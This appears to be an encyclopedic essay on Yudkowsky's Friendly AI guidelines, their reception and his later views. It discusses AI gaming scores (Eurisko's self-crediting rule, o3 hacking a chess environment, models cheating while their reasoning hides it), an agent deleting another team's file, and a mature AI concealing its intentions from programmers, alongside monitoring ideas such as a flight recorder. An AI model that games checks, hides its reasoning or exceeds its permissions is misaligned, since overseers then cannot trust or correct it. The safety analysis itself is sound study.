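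Yudkowsky gave the convergence on computronium as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly. If many different wrong goals lead to the destruction of humanity, the programmers can't count on a small error having small effects. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would also tend to defend it, unless the machinery for doubting its goals worked properly.

### Eurisko and wireheading

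Yudkowsky traced the oldest problem in Friendly AI to Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko generated rules of thumb, scored each one for its worth and could modify its own code. One of its first new rules soon reached nearly 999, the highest possible score. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see why it scored so well. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture.

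Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because rules with full access to the code could also change any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small layer of code to where the rules couldn't change it. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and Eurisko should delete them, but that rule was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

Wireheading takes its name from the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Yudkowsky often heard that it was unavoidable, because any mind would come to value the signal of success more than success itself. He replied that this argument has no stopping point, since a mind that decides its real goal is to increase a "pleasure counter" might as well decide its real goal is to believe that the counter has increased. This shows that the objection is badly put, but a badly designed system could still settle on increasing the counter,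 as Eurisko's rule did.

His better reply was that an AI compares possible futures using the goals it has now. If it foresees a future in which its counter is enormous but it has accomplished nothing, it will rate that future as a disaster. Eurisko couldn't foresee such outcomes, so he regarded its behaviour as a mistake that a moderately mature AI would recognise.

He thought Lenat's solution would work for any AI in its early stages, but a self-improving AI later has to be able to improve its goal system too. He therefore proposed that programmers tell a young AI that changing its goal system is probably very harmful. This would have the same effect as a ban at first, and would relax as the AI learned to predict what particular changes would do. However, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the literature in 2013 in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*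 and concluded that wireheading remained an unsolved problem in rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity.

### Rules the AI would write for itself

Yudkowsky thought that nobody could coerce an AI that can rewrite itself, so a safeguard would last only if the AI saw a reason for it. He expected that if someone replaced the AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one and deleted all memory of the change, the AI would eventually reinvent the fast one, and he wanted it to be able to reinvent its safeguards in the same way. He argued that programmers who imposed rules from outside would need further rules to protect the first ones and would end up treating every improvement in the AI's intelligence as a threat, a situation he called the Adversarial Swamp.

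Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have injunctions, rules that it follows even when its reasoning about the case at hand seems to favor breaking them. People use such rules to resist temptation. For example, someone who has decided to leave early for the airport does better not to reconsider while checking email. An AI wouldn't have this weakness, but a young one might need injunctions because it might be unable to predict the consequences of an action or see why they were bad. He warned that calling an injunction "unconditional" doesn't make it stronger in an AI, only less sensitive to circumstances.

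One safeguard Yudkowsky proposed was the ethical injunction, a rule with no exceptions, because an AI that decides to break it is more likely to be wrong than right. His main example was that the AI should never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. They know far more about Friendliness than a young AI does, so if the AI expects them to panic and rewrite it when they discover some thought, they are probably right to panic.

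Yudkowsky could easily imagine a superintelligence having good reasons to hide something from him, so this rule would have to expire. But a young AI that decides it has outgrown the rule has probably malfunctioned, like a person who feels too altruistic for power to corrupt. He suggested letting the AI ignore the rule once it had greater-than-human intelligence "plus a healthy margin of error". He considered this safe because an AI, unlike a person, wouldn't overrate itself just to escape an inconvenient rule. Even without that motive, the AI could still overrate itself if it measured its intelligence badly.

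### Why an AI might agree to limits

Yudkowsky expected programmers and a Friendly AI to agree once both stopped reasoning from their own point of view, and he called this agreement "unity of will." A young Friendly AI would recommend safeguards for another new, untested AI. It should recommend the same safeguards for itself, since nothing in its goals gives it special treatment.

The AI can apply the same argument to its future self. Suppose it knows only that a later version of itself believes it should hide something from the programmers. The programmers may have made a serious error, in which case hiding would be the Friendly thing to do. But it is more likely, and more dangerous, that the later AI has gone wrong. The later AI might give the same reasons in both cases, so its confidence doesn't show which one is true. The present AI should therefore want a safeguard that blocks every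 attempt to hide something. If the safeguard made an exception whenever the later AI felt justified, it would fail in the very cases it was meant to prevent.

This works only on an AI that is still Friendly when it considers the argument. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI that has stopped being Friendly probably won't care about ethical injunctions, and that one Friendly enough to follow them may well not need them. He thought they were useful mainly because they let the programmers and the AI prepare together for a possible later failure while the AI was still cooperating.

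He also wanted a mature AI to look for its own weaknesses in what he called wisdom tournaments, by working out how it would have behaved with unreliable hardware, false moral teaching or an instinct to kill. Running a damaged copy would be dangerous, so he preferred that the AI imagine one and watch all of the copy's thoughts. Two layers of safeguards would contain the imagined copy. If the weaker layer ever failed, he wanted the AI to stop, perhaps permanently.

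### The flight recorder

A mature AI that stopped being Friendly would probably realise that its best strategy was to pretend nothing had changed. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a flight recorder. The AI would run on completely predictable hardware, and a device that it could not tamper with would record every input and its exact timing. Investigators could then reconstruct any past state of the AI and look for the moment when it decided to hide its intentions. To escape detection, the AI would have to defeat every analysis tool that people had or might later invent.

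A full check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its whole existence, and people would have to build the analysis tools without the AI's help. Yudkowsky doubted that SIAI would have the resources for this at the start. As a less demanding substitute, the AI could help build a subsystem that continually wrote the AI's thoughts, in readable form, to storage that the AI couldn't alter. This "poor man's flight recorder" would work only if the intention to hide showed up in the record, people recognised it, and the subsystem recorded it before the AI could carry it out.

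Current language models show how hard the first condition is to meet. They often write out their reasoning as they work, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that when models cheated, this reasoning often did not mention it. Sometimes the reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. This doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's version, in which a separate subsystem would translate the AI's internal states, because current models produce the reasoning text themselves.

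### Two predictions

Yudkowsky expected mistakes to become rarer as AIs became more intelligent, and he expected many harmless failures before any catastrophic one.

Research on models that cheat at their tasks gives the first prediction mixed support. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, while the older o1-preview tried to in 36%. Every model AISI examined in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, but AISI found no clear link between capability and how often they did. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gave rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

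Some newer models cheat much less. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. Both models date from November 2026. The gap fits AISI's view that training methods matter a great deal, not only capability.

These rates don't quite measure what Yudkowsky was predicting, because he meant mistakes by an AI's own standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of Gray Swan's tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The score doesn't show whether the agent failed to foresee the harm, which more intelligence should fix, or was only trying to free up space, in which case more intelligence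 would just make it better at that.

Today's models also lack the goal system he proposed. They are neural networks that developers train on examples and scores, and nobody has given them Friendliness as their only supergoal, so their cheating can't show whether his design would work. It is more relevant to his warning about AIs evolved by selection for a score. If the score is winning at chess, he argued, whatever supergoals the AI starts with will collapse into "Win at chess", because selection removes any sensitivity to context that the score doesn't reward. Modern training is not blind evolution, but it can also reward a model for getting a high score the wrong way.

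Yudkowsky's second prediction was that there would be about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made an AI act against Friendliness, and dozens of obvious catastrophic failures before one that escaped notice. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. It rates 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them. They are consistent with most failures doing little damage, but we can't tell from them how many warnings people will get before a catastrophe.

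Small failures may also make larger ones more likely. Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn not to repeat its mistakes. But Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Training had rewarded the cheating, so the models had no reason to treat it as a mistake.

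Early failures serve as warnings only if someone notices them. Yudkowsky considered a "Nightmare Scenario" in which an innocent error destroys a young AI's goal system and the programmers miss it. At that stage the AI can already hide such errors but can't yet find them in its own code. The programmers would then see fewer failures as the catastrophe approached. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

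## What did the Guidelines ask of developers, and why did Yudkowsky abandon the design?

SIAI wrote its Guidelines on Friendly AI for other developers, who might build the first AI capable of a hard takeoff without ever having heard of these safeguards. Yudkowsky did not think any commercial system of 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but commercial AIs would keep improving. He wanted companies to design systems to which they could add Friendliness later without starting again. The Foresight Institute had set a precedent in nanotechnology by publishing guidelines to inform policy and advise developers on working responsibly.

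Yudkowsky expected that companies would have limited time to work on Friendliness and wouldn't want a data-mining program that argued with the chief executive about whether layoffs were unFriendly. If a company seriously thought its AI might one day surpass humans, SIAI recommended adding each structural feature one step before the AI would need it. For content, meaning what the AI should count as good, SIAI recommended doing the 10% of the work that gives 90% of the benefit. It planned to give its own AI as much Friendliness as a mind of that intelligence could use or store.

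Yudkowsky set out when each part of the structure becomes necessary:

| Feature | The AI needs it once... |
|---|---|
| External reference semantics (goals as hypotheses) | it can resist changes to its supergoals, or work out that such changes would defeat them |
| Shaper/anchor semantics (the reasons behind moral judgements) | its decisions depend on why its programmers' statements count as evidence |
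| Causal validity semantics (its own design as possibly mistaken) | it can conceive of a crisis in its own philosophy, and such a crisis could do harm |
| All three, working and tested | it has any real general intelligence |

Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics were simple enough to add to any existing AI with explicit goals. He also advised developers to derive every goal from a single goal system and to state goals explicitly rather than leave them implicit in procedures. Programmers can easily turn explicit subgoals into separate routines later, but recovering explicit subgoals from separate routines is much harder.

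This schedule assumes that developers will anticipate each stage. Yudkowsky pointed out that the start of a hard takeoff depends on an AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much it knows about Friendliness. An AI could therefore pass through several stages at once. He admitted that a company following the one-step rule would have "a lot of work to do" if a takeoff suddenly began.

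To give the programmers time to catch up, Yudkowsky proposed a controlled ascent, in which the AI slows its self-improvement. In a primitive AI, this could be a simple counter. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, it should stop pursuing improvements once it has made 50,000 that no programmer has approved, and at 51,000 it should save its state and shut down. It should check the counter after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve itself a great deal in an hour.

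The counter would miss a takeoff that needed fewer than 50,000 improvements, such as one consisting of a few very large ones. But it takes almost no effort to add, and Eurisko had run with no such protection. Yudkowsky found it disturbing that apparently nobody had considered the risk. By contrast, physicists on the Manhattan Project had taken seriously a supposed three-in-a-million chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had written a paper to rule it out.

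SIAI also hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who would advise other AI projects under non-disclosure agreements. Yudkowsky couldn't sign such agreements himself, because he expected to lead SIAI's own project. If another project entered a hard takeoff, he wanted it to call the Evangelist, and he wanted the Evangelist to tell no one else, not even him.

### The case against regulation and bans

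Yudkowsky relied on advice and persuasion because he thought laws would make things worse. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he warned against treating all existential risks (those that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it) as equally unacceptable. Someone who does this might reject a plan with a 20% risk and prefer one with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk, even though the second plan's overall risk is 85.5%.

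Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to arrive before other powerful technologies. A Friendly AI could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe. He also saw no benefit in delay, because more computing power would let less capable researchers create an AI without helping them make it Friendly. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project needn't fall far behind a careless one.

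Yudkowsky thought legislators would choose whatever rules sounded safest. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "absolute", and he expected people who thought this way to see most of his own design as a set of loopholes. Good rules would also be hard to enforce. Foresight advised nanotechnology developers to encrypt a self-replicating device's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check that fairly easily, but would struggle to check whether programmers have been honest with themselves in explaining their morality to an AI. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring modular code, which programmers who didn't understand the idea would follow by writing code that only looked modular.

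Yudkowsky preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. A review board would help only if some leading project was even less competent than the board, and it would hinder all the others.

This is hard to reconcile with his point about computing power. If hardware can make up for a lack of understanding, the leading project may be the one with the most hardware. Yudkowsky saw this, and said that safety would then depend on how widely AI researchers had accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. But one well-funded project whose developers remained unpersuaded could still cause a disaster.

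Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in 2000 that "we" should relinquish such technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity isn't united enough to be a "we". If some countries banned AI, computers would still get faster, putting AI within reach of other countries, then small groups, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He argued that anyone who thought the world could turn away from computing should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He expected a failed ban to drive research out of public view and give the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness.

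His alternative was selective support, which means speeding up the technology you want to arrive first. Supporters can do some good this way before they have any political power. The advice was also convenient for SIAI, which he recommended supporting.

### Early reception and Hibbard's critique

Two endorsements appear at the front of the document. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". K. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology and chaired the Foresight Institute, wrote that SIAI was starting to fill a major gap in what people knew about the future. Drexler had a connection to Yudkowsky, who was a Senior Associate of his institute. Goertzel's praise didn't commit him to the project's main aim. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012)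 thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee Friendliness, but they saw options other than holding AI back or plunging ahead.

In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather objected that an AI able to rewrite itself would discard any goals that clashed with its nature. They wanted to give AIs a social nature like ours and treat them as equals. Yudkowsky's argument against innate selfishness applies here too, because if programmers determine all of an AI's goals, it has no separate nature for Friendliness to clash with.

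Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a more detailed attack on 9 May 2003 in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), calling SIAI's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers, whose owners would decide what the AIs valued. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. Well-meaning researchers wouldn't prevent this, because wealthy organisations would buy their ideas or governments would seize them, as had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. Hibbard wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules.

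Yudkowsky replied within six hours. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the real danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to profit would fail, because it wouldn't understand how to give an AI that goal. People who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He found it hard to believe that anyone who did understand the problem would use the solution for something so petty.

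Yudkowsky listed and rejected six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that AI would enter society gradually, that anyone could give an AI any morality they liked, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. He accepted that ordinary politics might be able to handle programs incapable of rapid self-improvement. Goertzel suggested that much of the disagreement was about how quickly the change would happen.

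Yudkowsky was right that a regulator can't make a project build a Friendly AI if nobody knows how. But a regulator might stop it from building a dangerous one, and Yudkowsky had reason to want this because he feared that people would reach AI through sheer computing power. He also gave little support for his belief that skilled developers would be decent too. Hibbard was right that large companies would own the machines, since they build today's leading models, but he didn't explain how a regulator would recognise safe values in an AI's design.

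Hibbard also objected that the Guidelines relied on words they never defined. The recommendations about how an AI learns its supergoal used terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions", and he found no rigorous standard for them even in the longer text. Companies could therefore define these terms to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky conceded most of this, and called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He said a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. But he had never meant the Guidelines to restrain unwilling companies. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to have written the same ones.

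The plan for a young AI had a similar gap. Hibbard pointed out that it would need to become superintelligent before it could derive Friendliness from the psychology humans share. Until then, its programmers would decide what it learned to value. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI shouldn't be acting in the real world at all, and if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said. He agreed that the theory wasn't finished until it specified how to teach the AI.

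Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about intelligence. Hibbard thought that Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind updates probabilities as evidence arrives, wasn't enough without sensory experience and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine and said that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. They were partly addressing different questions. Probability theory determines which conclusions the evidence supports, but a programmer still needs a practical way to reach them, and Hibbard thought this was missing.

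Hibbard's own design would learn to recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine them into one value for all of humanity and act to increase it over the long term. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, replied that this assumed a superintelligence would be worse than ordinary people at telling humans from drawings. But an AI could know the difference and still prefer the drawings if its training had rewarded something that drawings and people have in common.

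### A new definition of Friendliness

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* replaced only the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI should aim at. Yudkowsky now wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want under better conditions. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A grants his request but doesn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known.

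Yudkowsky extended this idea to cover people's lack of wisdom as well as their lack of facts. The AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together", and it should act where their wishes agreed. It should need much stronger agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying it.

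Within two days, he decided that such rules might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make the design too hard to improve later. He complained that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years was still current when he published it. *Creating Friendly AI* dates from that period.

Yudkowsky also said he used to be a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but by 2004 he was no longer sure of this principle, which is close to the one behind the Sysop scenario. An AI that followed each individual's volition separately might turn infants into something other than human adults, because a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become one.

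Yudkowsky therefore wanted to start from the volition of humanity as a whole. People could later choose a system based on individuals, but a system that began with individuals could not change its own ground rules. The danger is that a majority might choose something terrible. If 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise everyone else, which Yudkowsky called "a real possibility". He thought the most the programmers could do was appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not change the outcome.

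Hibbard doubted that humanity's wishes would converge, though he agreed that the new theory had removed the undefined terms. If they didn't converge, SIAI's AI would safely shut itself down, but that wouldn't stop others from building a superintelligence by different methods. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's overall plan.

### What he rejected and what he kept

In 2004 Yudkowsky distinguished the errors in *Creating Friendly AI* from his earlier assumption, formed at sixteen, that a powerful enough AI would need no such design. He wrote of the 2001 theory that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close".

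In a series of blog posts in September 2008, Yudkowsky described how his thinking had changed. *That Tiny Note of Discord* is about his beliefs from 1997 to 2000, before the 2001 design. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* is about how slowly he let go of them after he started working on AI morality. *My Naturalistic Awakening* covers the period just after the design, when he still took the human mind as his starting point. While planning a science-fiction story about a device that forced certain outcomes without thinking, he realised that natural selection, human intelligence and the device all steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. He wrote that this realisation was when he first looked back and saw that he had been a fool.

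This changed how he thought about a Friendly AI. In 2001 he had wanted to build a mind with at least as much philosophical sophistication as any human, and named Martin Luther King as the target. In 2004 he preferred the term "Really Powerful Optimization Process", and said that the AI would have no moral authority. He thought people should work out their own philosophies, and the AI should "shut up and help".

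He also demanded more precision. In 2001 he had suggested that a good enough structure might make up for programmers who taught the AI by gut instinct. By 2004 he thought the hard part was specifying a goal that would survive the AI's changes to itself and wouldn't automatically wipe out humanity, which he said required "actual math". In another 2008 post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he concluded that the only thing that could have protected him from his early ignorance was refusing to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

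Yudkowsky kept his focus on the structure of the goal system. He still thought it foolish to write a list of moral principles into an AI, and that its programmers should have no special say in humanity's future. He also wanted a design that allowed for the programmers being wrong, and he saw "the foundations of the extrapolated volition model" in his earlier work.

Yudkowsky later lost confidence that anyone would solve the problem in time. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers grow modern AIs through training and don't get to choose the goals that result. They expected any superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone. They didn't say that a Friendly AI was impossible in principle, but they thought nobody was close to knowing how to build one. They called for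 an international ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would enforce partly by controlling the specialised chips it needs. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called this kind of policy "relinquishment" and said that humanity wasn't united enough to carry it out.
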